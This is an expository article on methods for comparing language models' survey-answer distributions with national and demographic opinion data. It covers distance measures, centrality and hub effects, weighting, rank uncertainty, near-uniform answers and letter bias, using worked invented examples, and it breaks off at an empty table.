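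Santurkar and colleagues handled refusals and hedging options by hand. They left refusals out of the distance and compared refusal rates separately. They placed a final hedging option, such as "neither", at the average position of the others. For the options "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", the positions are 1, 2 and 1.5. The two ends of this scale are one unit apart, so dividing the distance by $N-1$ with all three options counted would give people with opposite views a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0. *ChronoCulture* avoids this by dividing by the actual length of the scale.

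Some questions have answers with no natural order. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA had a clear order. Santurkar and colleagues had treated the US questions in this dataset as ordered. One question asks whether men or women in high office are more honest, with the options "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". The Wasserstein distance for such a question depends on the arbitrary order in which the options were written. But Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that the Jensen–Shannon distance is sensitive to rarely chosen options and may overstate differences.

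### Comparing averages

A simpler approach is to number the options and compare the model's average answer with the country's. Researchers often square the difference, which makes large gaps count for more. With options numbered from 1 to 4, Model M's average is 1.80. The averages for Countries X, Y and Z are 2.35, 1.43 and 2.50, so the squared differences are 0.30, 0.14 and 0.49.

The difference between two averages is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares with their signs kept, whereas the Wasserstein distance is the sum of their absolute sizes. If all the gaps have the same sign, as they do for Model M and Country X, the two measures give the same information. If the signs differ, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the difference between averages.

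Comparing averages can hide large differences between countries. Country Z is split between two opposed camps and has an average of 2.50. A country of moderates with shares of (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) has the same average, so the difference in averages is 0. The total variation distance between the two countries is 0.80, because four in five people in one country would have to change their answers to match the other's distribution. The normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.27.

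Models' answers can also cancel out in an average. Merzlyakova and colleagues gave three small models short stories that did not contain enough information to answer a question about a man and a woman, then asked how far the models agreed with statements about them. The average bias was close to zero, even though the models had often given strong ratings, some reinforcing a stereotype and some contradicting it. The researchers needed a second measure, the share of strongly stereotyped answers, to detect this.

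Averages also require answer options that have an order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared models with WVS respondents on 193 questions, but had to leave out 18 whose options had no order wherever it used averages.

The Inglehart–Welzel map, which Nguyen and Ahmad used, is a scoring method of this kind. Its two axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the answers to the map's ten questions, so a country's position depends only on its average answers. The distance between a model at $(x_m, y_m)$ and a country at $(x_c, y_c)$ is the length of a straight line on the map:

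$$d_{map} = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

Differences can cancel out twice on the map, first between people who answer the same question and then between questions. A model that is more religious than a country but less proud of its nation could land at exactly the same position as the country. But unlike the other measures, the map shows the direction of a difference. A total variation distance of 0.35 doesn't show whether the model is more or less secular than the country.

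### Why Model M has two closest countries

| Distance from Model M | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.60 | X |
| Kullback–Leibler, model first (base 2) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 2.08 | X |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 | Y |
| Normalised Wasserstein | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | Y |
| Squared difference of averages | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.49 | Y |

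Country X is closest to Model M by total variation because fewer of its people would have to change their answers to match it, but some of them would have to move further. The 20% who disagree strongly would each have to move two steps to "agree", and another 15% would have to move one step from "disagree" to "agree". In Country Y, 43% would have to change, but each by only one step, mostly from "agree strongly" to "agree".

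Merging the options into agree and disagree makes the case for Country Y clearer. In both Model M and Country Y, 90% of answers agree, compared with 55% in Country X. If the goal is to find the country that shares the model's view, Country Y seems the better answer here, but total variation does not rank Country Y as closer.

The Jensen–Shannon distance also puts Country Y first, because a gap counts for more when one of the shares is zero or very small. The share for "disagree strongly" is 0 in Model M and 0.20 in Country X, and this 20-point gap contributes 0.10 of the total divergence of 0.18 between them. In the comparison with Country Y, two 40-point gaps contribute only 0.06 and 0.08, because both shares are well above zero. The distance does not depend on which options mean agreement, so shuffling the four options would not change it.

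A small change to the model's answers can reverse the Jensen–Shannon ranking without changing the Wasserstein ranking. If the model gives "disagree strongly" 0.03 instead of 0, and "agree" 0.57 instead of 0.60, the Jensen–Shannon distance becomes 0.35 for Country X and 0.36 for Country Y, so Country X comes first. The Wasserstein distances are 0.16 and 0.14, so Country Y still comes first. A researcher who runs the prompt only a few times could easily miss an option with a probability of 0.03 and record it as 0. The closest country by Jensen–Shannon distance can therefore depend on the number of runs.

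### Which measures researchers use

Later studies often choose the measure by the type of question. Elle uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. Total variation would also have suited the unordered answers, according to Elle, but the other two measures were more popular. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which predicts voters' preferences, follows the same rule. Applying the rule still takes judgment, as that paper classes age and income as ordered but education as unordered, although surveys often record education as a series of rising levels.

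Williams and colleagues use the normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest. The two measures work well together because total variation equals the Wasserstein distance when all different answers are treated as equally far apart. They are identical on a yes/no question.

Normalised Wasserstein distance and total variation are still not quite comparable. On the same question, the normalised Wasserstein distance can never be larger than total variation, because no response can be moved further than the full length of the answer scale. On long scales it is often much smaller. A country that answered more of the ordered questions will therefore tend to get a higher similarity score. This matters less for the WVS, where countries answer much the same questionnaire, than for GlobalOpinionQA, where they answered different sets of questions.

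Srewa and colleagues instead choose their main measure by dataset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence for GlobalOpinionQA, which they describe as mostly unordered, and the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA, which they describe as mostly ordered. This is probably wrong for many questions, because GlobalOpinionQA includes plenty of ordered scales, and the 40% figure from Merzlyakova and colleagues suggests that most of OpinionQA has no clear order.

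Other researchers report more than one measure. *Emulate or Estimate?* gives both total variation and Wasserstein distances. Merzlyakova and colleagues give the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance and the average of the two. The average is harder to interpret than it looks because the larger distance contributes more to it, even though the two are weighted equally. When the models answered in their own words, the Jensen–Shannon distance made up about two thirds of the combined figure. For Model M and Country X, it makes up 70%.

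Reporting two measures is most useful when they disagree. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to reproduce the results of a survey of 20 cybersecurity practitioners. By the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the models were all fairly close to the practitioners. The researchers then used the chi-square divergence, which squares each gap and divides it by the human share:

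$$\chi^2(m\,\|\,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(m_i - c_i)^2}{c_i}$$

This produced a very different ranking of the models, and most of them now matched the practitioners poorly. Giarimpampa and colleagues concluded that the models had the general shape of the answers right but gave too much weight to options that few people chose. Chi-square divergence magnifies such errors because it divides by the share of people who chose each option. The divergence between Model M and Country Z is 6.60, and 6.05 of that comes from "agree", which only 5% of Country Z chose.

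The choice of measure matters less when the differences are large. Srewa and colleagues trained three small models with several methods and compared the models' answers with predicted distributions for countries. The same method ranked first for all three models under both the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. But the two measures gave different scores. Before this training, the answers of one model, Gemma-2-2B, had an average similarity of 0.682 by Jensen–Shannon and 0.783 by Wasserstein.

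Countries ranked next to each other are often much closer together than that. In Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1, only 0.002 separated the United States from Chile, and a different measure could easily reverse their order.

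## What decides a country's place in the ranking

A country can rank first because it shares the model's particular views or because its answers are close to the average of all countries. The score combines these two effects, but algebra can separate them for one distance measure.

### Splitting the distance

The algebra is exact for the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared gaps between two distributions, option by option. Let $q$ be the model distribution, $p$ the country distribution and $a$ the *world average*, which is the mean of all the country distributions with each country counted equally. The gap between model and country is the model's departure from the average minus the country's departure, $(q-a)-(p-a)$. Squaring it gives

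$$|q-p|^2 = |q-a|^2 + |p-a|^2 - 2\,(q-a)\cdot(p-a)$$

The dot means multiplying the two departures option by option and adding up the products.

The model's distance from the average, $|q-a|^2$, is the same for every country, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The country's distance from the average, $|p-a|^2$, doesn't depend on the model. Only the product $(q-a)\cdot(p-a)$, or *shared departure*, depends on both the model and the country. It is positive if they differ from the average in the same direction and negative if they differ in opposite directions.

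The average of Countries X, Y and Z is (0.48, 0.17, 0.12, 0.23). If a model gave exactly these shares, its shared departure would be zero for every country, and only each country's own distance from the average would remain. These distances are 0.057 for Country X, 0.070 for Country Z and 0.090 for Country Y, so Country X would rank first even though the model only reproduces the average. The other measures don't divide as cleanly into these two parts, but total variation, the Jensen–Shannon distance and the normalised Wasserstein distance rank the three countries in the same order.

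A model can even lean towards one country and still be closest to another. If a model's answer distribution is 90% the average and 10% Country Y, it is (0.505, 0.170, 0.118, 0.207). This distribution differs from the average only in the direction of Country Y, but its squared distance is 0.066 from Country X and 0.073 from Country Y. Country Y ranks first only when it makes up more than about 13% of the mixture.

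Model M is a different case:

| | Model's distance from average | Country's distance from average | Twice the shared departure | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.2733 | 0.0573 | 0.1456 | 0.1850 |
| Country Y | 0.2733 | 0.0896 | 0.0411 | 0.3218 |
| Country Z | 0.2733 | 0.0700 | −0.1867 | 0.5300 |

Country X is closest to the average, but it also shares the largest departure from the average with Model M, so it would rank first even if all three countries were equally far from the average. Country Z is closer to the average than Country Y but ranks last because it departs from the average in the opposite direction to the model.

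Whether a central position should count as similarity depends on what the researcher wants to know. The whole distance is the right measure of whose population answers most like the model, and a model with average answers really is closer to Country X than to Country Y. But only a shared departure from the average is evidence that a model has picked up a particular country's outlook, perhaps from its training text.

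### Hubs

A country's own distance from the average matters more as the number of questions grows. This distance is never negative, so it adds up across questions. Shared departures can be positive or negative, so they mostly cancel out if the model's departures are unrelated to the country's. Over $n$ unrelated questions, the difference between two countries' own distances grows roughly in proportion to $n$, while accidental shared departures grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

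The same effect is well known in nearest-neighbour search, where a few points, called *hubs*, are the nearest neighbours of many others. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) attributes this to "spatial centrality": the closer a point is to the mean of the data, the more likely it is to be the nearest neighbour of another point chosen at random. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that a hub can still be quite far from all other points, with "no guarantee" that it is meaningfully close to its neighbours.

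Interviewing more people would not solve the problem. According to *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, hubness comes from the shape of the data and does not go away with a larger sample. It disappears when the points are spread evenly over a sphere, which here would mean that every country is equally far from the average. Survey answers are also less extreme than the textbook cases, because answers to different questions are correlated, so a survey of 144 questions has far fewer than 144 independent dimensions. How much centrality affects a real ranking has to be checked with data.

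### Comparing the model with the average human

The most useful data come from the WVS study that Liu and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Besides GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, they tested Aya-23, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They began each request for percentages with five example questions that showed the format, using random percentages. The score was one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance.

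GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, but largely the same countries scored high or low across models. The United States, Chile, Thailand, Canada, Mongolia and Slovakia scored high, while Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt scored low. Among the ten countries for which the paper gives all eight models' scores, Chile always scored highest and either China or Vietnam scored lowest, even with the three Chinese models. Similar training text could explain this pattern, and so could the countries' own distances from the average, which don't depend on the model tested.

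One of the paper's plots helps to distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues also scored the average human distribution against each country, as they did the models, and compared the result with DeepSeek-R1's score. Countries closer to the average human also tended to be closer to DeepSeek-R1. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, all near the top of DeepSeek-R1's list, were closer to the average human than to the model. The United States was about equally close to both, and some other developed countries were closer to the model.

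Liu and colleagues were surprised by the high scores for Slovakia and Mongolia, and suggested that the model might have learned about these countries indirectly, from regional media or text in other languages. A simpler explanation is that both countries' answers are close to the average. The mix of countries in the survey may also raise Chile's score. Twelve of the 66 countries and territories are Spanish-speaking, so an average that counts every country equally will be closer to Latin American opinion than one weighted by population.

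Liu and colleagues describe a country as "under-aligned" if the model's score for it is lower than the average human's. This test is stricter than it seems, because with squared distances a model is closer to a country than the average is only if twice the shared departure exceeds the model's own squared distance from the average. Model M and Country X clearly depart from the average in the same direction, but M would still fail the test for X because its squared distance from X is 0.185, compared with 0.057 for the average. Aya-23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 failed it for every country. They may still lean towards some countries, but any lean is small compared with their distance from the average.

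The United States and Chile therefore seem to have almost the same score for different reasons. The United States shares more of DeepSeek-R1's departures from the average, while Chile is closer to the average. This reading is approximate because the algebra is exact only for squared distance, and the study used Wasserstein distance.

Centrality also makes rankings look more stable than the models' answers are. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the new country scores had a correlation of 0.966 to 0.997 with the old ones, depending on the model. Some of this correlation comes from centrality, because each country's distance from the average stays the same however much the model's answers change. Two models with unrelated opinions could have highly correlated country scores for the same reason.

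### What the average over questions hides

The model's distance from the average cancels out of the ranking only if every country answered the same questions. In GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues could compare a country with the model only on questions its respondents had answered. A country can therefore score higher just because its questions were easier for the model to match.

A country's score depends partly on which questions its people were asked. For example, a model's similarity to two countries with identical opinions might be 0.80 on political questions and 0.50 on religious ones. The country asked 90 political and 10 religious questions would score 0.77, while the country asked 50 of each would score 0.65. The safest remedy is to compare countries only on questions they all answered, though this can leave few questions. Another is to subtract each question's average similarity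 across all countries before averaging, which removes much of the difference in difficulty between questions.

Even when countries are scored on the same questions, their ranking depends on how those questions are weighted. GlobalOpinionQA has about six Pew questions for every WVS question. For example, country A might have an average similarity of 0.70 on the Pew questions and 0.50 on the WVS questions, while country B has 0.65 and 0.69. A plain average over all the questions puts A ahead, 0.67 to 0.66. Giving the two surveys equal weight puts B ahead, 0.67 to 0.60.

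Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, avoid some of this by averaging within each area of values first and then across areas, so that an area with many questions doesn't dominate. They compared models with demographic groups in 59 countries, then averaged across the groups in each country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* similarly limits the weight of near-duplicate questions. The European Social Survey had tried three wordings of each of three climate questions, and the study counts the three wordings of each as one question.

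No weighting is neutral, because someone has to choose the areas. The choice of questions can also affect the results. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a respondent's country explained at least as much of the variation in similarity scores on the full set of questions as 15 social characteristics combined. On the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of being rich or following rules, country explained much less for most models. A ranking based on political questions may partly reflect a country's current politics and media rather than deeper values.

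### Weights and dates

A country's shares also depend on whether researchers apply the pollsters' weights. *Design weights* correct for unequal chances of selection. *Post-stratification weights* also make the sample match the population's mix of age, gender, education and region, according to the European Social Survey. The formulas in Durmus et al. and Liu et al. include neither kind of weight.

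Leaving out the survey weights can easily change a country's score by more than the gap between adjacent countries in the ranking. If graduates make up 40% of a sample but 20% of the population, and 70% of graduates but 40% of other people agree with a statement, the unweighted share that agrees is 52% and the weighted share is 46%. On a yes/no question, the total variation distance between the unweighted and weighted distributions is 0.06. The effect on an average over many questions will usually be smaller, but it won't necessarily cancel out, since graduates may differ from other people in the same direction on many subjects.

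Another kind of weight matters only when researchers combine countries, because it leaves each country's own distribution unchanged. The World Values Survey (2023) weights each of its 3,036 Chinese respondents at 0.329, and the World Values Survey (2024) weights each of its 1,200 Philippine respondents at 0.833, so both samples count as 1,000 people. Without these weights, China would count about two and a half times as heavily as the Philippines in a world average of all respondents. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses post-stratification weights but leaves out weights for population size so that large countries don't drive the results.

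A country's fieldwork date within WVS wave 7 can also affect its place. Liu and colleagues compared models with three successive WVS waves on 75 shared questions and found the highest scores for the latest wave. If models match recent opinion better, a country surveyed late in a wave has a small advantage over one surveyed early. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues included only countries where the model did about as well as the average human in wave 7, which probably tilts the comparison towards that wave.

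### Noise from a limited number of answers

Researchers who build the model distribution by repeating a prompt have another source of error. With $n$ runs, the share $\hat q_i$ for each option varies around its true value with a variance of $q_i(1-q_i)/n$. These variances add to the expected squared distance:

$$E\,|\hat q-p|^2 = |q-p|^2 + \frac{1-\sum_i q_i^2}{n}$$

For Model M, the sum of the squared shares is 0.46, so using five runs adds 0.108 to the expected squared distance and using 100 runs adds 0.005. The added amount doesn't depend on the country, so the order of the countries by expected squared distance stays the same.

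Chance variation in a single set of runs can still change the order. If Model M is run five times, there is about a one in six chance that it answers "agree strongly" at least three times, which would put Country Y ahead of Country X. Over many questions, this variation largely averages out.

The error is a bigger problem when comparing models, because it is larger for models whose answers vary more. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and, with five runs, reaches its maximum of 0.15 for a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. The true squared distance from Country Y is 0.286 for this evenly spread model and 0.322 for Model M. With five runs each, the expected squared distances are 0.436 and 0.430, so Model M would seem slightly closer. Researchers can remove the error, on average, by subtracting $(1-\sum_i \hat q_i^2)/(n-1)$ from each squared distance.

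Other measures have no such simple correction, and noise from too few runs may affect countries unequally, which can hide a good match. With total variation distance, using only five runs raises Model M's expected distance from Country X from 0.35 to 0.46, but its distance from Country Y only from 0.43 to 0.48. The model and Country X have the same share for "agree strongly", so any error in that share increases the distance. The gap between the model and Country Y on that option is so large that errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

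The sample of people adds a similar error, but with 1,000 respondents it raises the expected squared distance by less than 0.001.

### How certain is a rank?

A rank looks exact even when the scores behind it are nearly tied. One way to measure the uncertainty is the *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on resampled data. To resample 150 questions, a researcher draws 150 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher scores and ranks every country on this new set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of a country's ranks give its interval. The researcher has to use the same draw for every country, because a question that is hard for the model to match in one country is often hard in others.

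In a hypothetical list based on 150 questions, the first country is closer to the model than the second by 0.03 on 90 questions, and the second is closer by 0.04 on the other 60. The first country's average lead is 0.002, the same as the gap between the United States and Chile in DeepSeek-R1's list. But it would lead in only about 77% of the resampled lists, so the 95% interval for each country's rank would run from first to second place. A third country with a similar score would widen both intervals.

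The interval for a country's rank can be wide even when the scores are well measured. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for calculating these intervals, uses the average mathematics scores of pupils in OECD countries in 2018. The 95% interval for the United Kingdom's rank ran from 7th to 23rd. When the calculation covered all countries' ranks at once, the intervals were narrow at the bottom, with only two possible ranks each for Mexico and Chile, but wide in the middle, where Germany's ran from 7th to 24th. Claims about the whole list need intervals that are all correct together, but a single country's interval is enough for a claim about that country if it was chosen in advance.

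Studies of language models more often publish intervals for scores than for ranks, and they differ in what they resample. Williams and colleagues resampled 500 model responses per question, which measures noise from the model but not from the choice of questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* gives a 95% interval for each country's difference from the overall average, based on 5,000 resamples of the survey respondents.

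That study also resampled the models' answers, which widened the interval for GPT-5.5's overall score from 0.581–0.582 to 0.569–0.591. Sampling people therefore added little uncertainty compared with the model's own variation. The differences between countries stayed stable, as one would expect from the algebra if changes in the models' answers mostly moved all countries' scores together. The study did not fully test how the choice of questions affects the results, because a question could drop out only if a model had sometimes refused it, and every resample kept at least 41 of the 45.

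*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) resamples topics as well as answers. In each of 10,000 draws, the researchers pick ten pairs of topics with replacement and use the same pairs for every model and language. They also recalculate their index with each pair left out in turn. They treat a country's rank as purely descriptive and allow ties.

Resampling whole topics is usually better than resampling single questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that people's answers to different questions are often correlated, though common measures treat the questions as independent. Four questions about women's roles, for example, aren't four independent pieces of evidence about which country is closer to the model. For each question, one can calculate how much closer the model is to one country than to the other. If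 these differences have a correlation of 0.5 within groups of four questions, the correct interval for the gap between the two countries' scores is about 58% wider than one that ignores the grouping.

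## What happens when the model answers almost uniformly

A model that gives every option the same probability shares no opinion with any country, but the country score still ranks one country first. On the four-option question, such a model's distribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its base-2 Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.06 from Country X, 0.44 from Country Y and 0.38 from Country Z, so the 2023 score is 0.94 for X, 0.56 for Y and 0.62 for Z. Model M, which leans towards agreement, scored at most 0.61 with any of the three.

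Country X comes first because its people spread their answers most evenly. The normalised entropies of X, Y and Z are 0.99, 0.62 and 0.73, and the scores rank the countries in the same order. Country X would still score 0.94 if everyone there switched to the opposite answer, so its rank doesn't depend on what its people believe.

### Which distances follow entropy

Distance and entropy can rank countries differently, as two more invented countries show. In Country S, 61% chose "agree strongly" and 13% chose each of the other options. In Country T, 33% chose each of the first three options and 1% chose "disagree strongly". The table gives each country's distance from a uniform answer, with the most even country on the left.

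| | X | T | S | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Kullback–Leibler, country first (base 2) | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Kullback–Leibler, model first (base 2) | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Normalised Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

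Of these measures, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the country first always follows the entropy order. If $u$ is the uniform distribution over $N$ options and $c$ is the country distribution,

$$KL(c\,\|\,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \log\frac{c_i}{1/N} = \log N - H(c)$$

Since $N$ is the same for every country, higher entropy means lower divergence. This also holds for averages over many questions, provided the countries answered the same ones. The average divergence then depends on the average entropy before normalisation, so questions with more options count for more.

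With the model first, the formula becomes

$$KL(u\,\|\,c) = -\log N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log c_i$$

A single rare option can now outweigh all the others. Country T has the second-highest entropy in the table but is the second-furthest from uniform, because only 1% of its people chose the last option. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how models represent differing human views, warns that the direction of this divergence is "consequential".

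Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance fall in between. Measured from a uniform answer, both depend on the sizes of a country's shares but not on which options have them. They must agree with entropy about which of two countries is closer to uniform when one country's top option, top two options, top three options and so on always have at least as large a combined share as the other's. For example, Country Y's most popular option has 70% of the answers and Country Z's has 45%. Their top two options have 90% each, and their top three have 97% and 95%. Country Z is therefore closer to uniform by both measures.

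Countries S and T don't meet this condition. The top option has a larger share of the answers in S, but the top three together have a larger share in T. Jensen–Shannon distance puts S closer to uniform, while total variation puts T closer. Total variation agrees with entropy throughout the table, but the two can disagree. If Country S had 55% on its top option and 15% on each of the others, its entropy would be 0.85, higher than Country T's, but its total variation distance from uniform would be 0.30, still larger than Country T's.

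Wasserstein distance also depends on where the answers lie on the scale. By this measure, Country Z is closer to uniform than S or T, despite its lower entropy, because its two opposing groups balance each other. If countries were ranked by average answer instead, Country Z would come first, ahead of Country X, because its average of 2.50 is the same as that of a uniform answer.

The 2023 score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, so its ranking for a uniform model is only roughly an entropy ranking.

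### A model can lean and still look uniform

Real models rarely answer exactly uniformly, but even a strong lean toward one country's answers may not change the ranking. Suppose a model's distribution is a mixture of the uniform distribution and Country Y's answers. By squared distance, Country X ranks first until Country Y makes up about 56% of the mixture. When the mixture is half uniform and half Country Y, its Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.16 from Country X and 0.24 from Country Y. In the earlier mixture with the world average, a share of only about 13% was enough to rank Country Y first.

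The earlier algebra also works with the uniform distribution as the reference point instead of the world average. A country's squared distance from uniform then counts against it whatever the model answers. That distance is 0.005 for Country X and 0.286 for Country Y, so an evenly divided country has an advantage with every model. If a model is close to uniform, then even when it leans the same way as Country Y, its lean is too small to make up the difference.

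### Forty-three models and the US census

The main evidence that real models behave like this comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, first released in 2023 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. They asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

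The questions concern facts such as sex, health insurance and income, not opinions. A language model has no sex or income, so it has no correct answer to give. But the human distributions are unusually precise, because they are based on about 3.2 million people.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues computed each model's answer distribution from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. Before any correction, the entropy of that distribution hardly varied from question to question. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, yet a given base model had about the same entropy on both. Entropy rose with model size instead, which suggested that something other than the questions' content was driving the answers.

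#### The pull of the letter "A"

That something was largely the letter "A". To measure it, the researchers presented the answers to each question in many different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to content should then choose each letter equally often on average. *A-bias* is the departure from this:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{N}$$

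On a two-option question, a model that always chooses "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models of up to a few billion parameters. Post-trained models had about as much A-bias as base models. On the question about sex, reversing the order of the two answers could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

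Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also separated the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of coming first in the list, by shuffling letters and positions independently. The letter mattered more, particularly in small models. They suspected this was because "A" often begins English sentences. To check, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured "I". Using letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the number of questions with a clear letter bias. But the models then favoured particular positions more, so changing the labels alone doesn't solve the problem.

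#### Averaging over the order of the options

They correct for this by averaging each answer's probability over all possible orders of the options. They used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because each query cost money. The result is the model's *adjusted* distribution.

If a model chooses only by letter, its adjusted distribution is exactly uniform, because each answer appears under each letter equally often. A near-uniform adjusted distribution can therefore come from a model that chose "A" with near certainty every time, so it doesn't show that the model was uncertain in any single prompt.

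The ranking can change completely depending on how much of this averaging a researcher does. Take a model that always answers "A" to the four-option question:

| Orders used | Model distribution | Closest country |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Y |
| Original and reversed | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | Z |
| All 24 orders | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | X |

The model has no opinion in any of the three rows. Williams and colleagues used the simpler correction in the middle row, reversing the scale for half of their samples. Correcting for order was justified because reversing the scale moved their models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They thought the small size of their base model, Phi-3-mini, might explain such a strong effect. Reversal evens out position bias between the two ends of a scale, but not between the ends and the middle.

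#### What remained after the adjustment

After full adjustment, base models of every size had normalised entropy close to 1 on every question. The differences between them before adjustment came mostly from letter and order bias. Post-trained models' entropy varied more from question to question but was still generally higher than that of the census answers.

The researchers then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each model to the US population, to each of the 50 states and to a uniform distribution. On average, every model was closer to uniform than to any of the human populations. GPT-4 came closest to the human populations, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Post-training did not consistently bring models closer to the census, although it seemed to do so for the larger ones.

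The direction of the divergence probably makes that count look worse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the divergence between any distribution and the uniform one is the difference in their entropies. This is true of the model's divergence from uniform, because the uniform distribution comes second. But in the comparison with people, the census comes second, and the divergence heavily penalizes a model for giving answers that are rare in the census. Suppose 95% of people answer "no", and a model gives "no" a probability of 75%. The model's total variation distance is 0.20 from the people and 0.25 from uniform, so it is closer to the people. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.32 from the people and 0.19 from uniform, so by that measure it is closer to uniform. GPT-4 might have been closer to the census on more than six questions by another measure.

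The researchers also ran a test that does not depend on this choice. They had models fill in the whole questionnaire, one question at a time, with the earlier answers in the prompt, and trained a classifier to tell these questionnaires from real census records. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model they tested, with or without random option orders. The main findings also held under eight other prompt wordings, including the one from the 2023 country comparison.

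### From American states to countries

Because the models answered almost uniformly, every model appeared more similar to states whose people's answers were spread more evenly across the options, as the arithmetic predicts. The same pattern appeared before the adjustment, so randomising the order of the options did not create it.

Census questions are a special case, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the work with surveys and scores that other researchers had used. For the United States, they compared models with 60 demographic groups on around 1,500 opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, using the Wasserstein-based alignment score. For countries, they compared models with 60 national populations on around 2,300 Pew and WVS questions from GlobalOpinionQA, using the 2023 country score. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost.

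Every model's adjusted answers were more similar to a uniform distribution than to the answers of any country or demographic group. A country's similarity to a model rose roughly linearly with the entropy of the country's answers, especially after the adjustment.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the American data to check this explanation against published results. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. These were the groups whose answers were closest to uniform for income, ideology and religion. The models poorly matched people over 65 and widowed people, whose answers were the furthest from uniform for age and marital status. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the finding linking post-trained models to liberal, educated, wealthy Americans could also be an artefact of letter and order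 bias.

The entropy explanation has the strongest support in base models. If their adjusted answers are almost uniform on every question, very little shared opinion is left to explain the ranking. For post-trained models, a link between entropy and similarity is weaker evidence, because countries with evenly divided answers might also be well represented in the training text. Both explanations would then predict much the same ranking. Models with different training data showed the same trend, which favours the entropy explanation, but most large models learn from similar collections of web text.

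Before the adjustment, three post-trained models were exceptions in the American opinion data, because their similarity to the demographic groups did not follow the groups' entropy. They were Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, the models whose initial training used the most computation. After the adjustment, the paper reports the entropy trend for all models. The exceptions are weak evidence that these models have opinions of their own, since an opinion should survive a change in the order of the options. The size of these models is still a reason for caution about extending the result to later ones.

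### What shuffling a model's answers reveals

In *Position*, a paper on how AI systems could reflect differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested how much entropy alone can explain a model's similarity to a country. They compared base models with post-trained versions on the 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that both Americans and Japanese had answered, and also reported results for Germany. They showed each model three example questions before the survey question, read the probabilities it gave the answer letters, and averaged them over five prompts with different example answers.

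They then shuffled each model's shares among the options and measured the distance again. Shuffling preserves the entropy but breaks the link between the shares and the answers. If entropy explained all the similarity, the average distance should stay about the same.

The table gives the results for the United States. The entropies are not normalised, and the entropy of Americans' answers is 0.99. Alpaca and Tulu are two post-trained versions of the base model LLaMA.

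| Base → post-trained | Entropy | Jensen–Shannon distance | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
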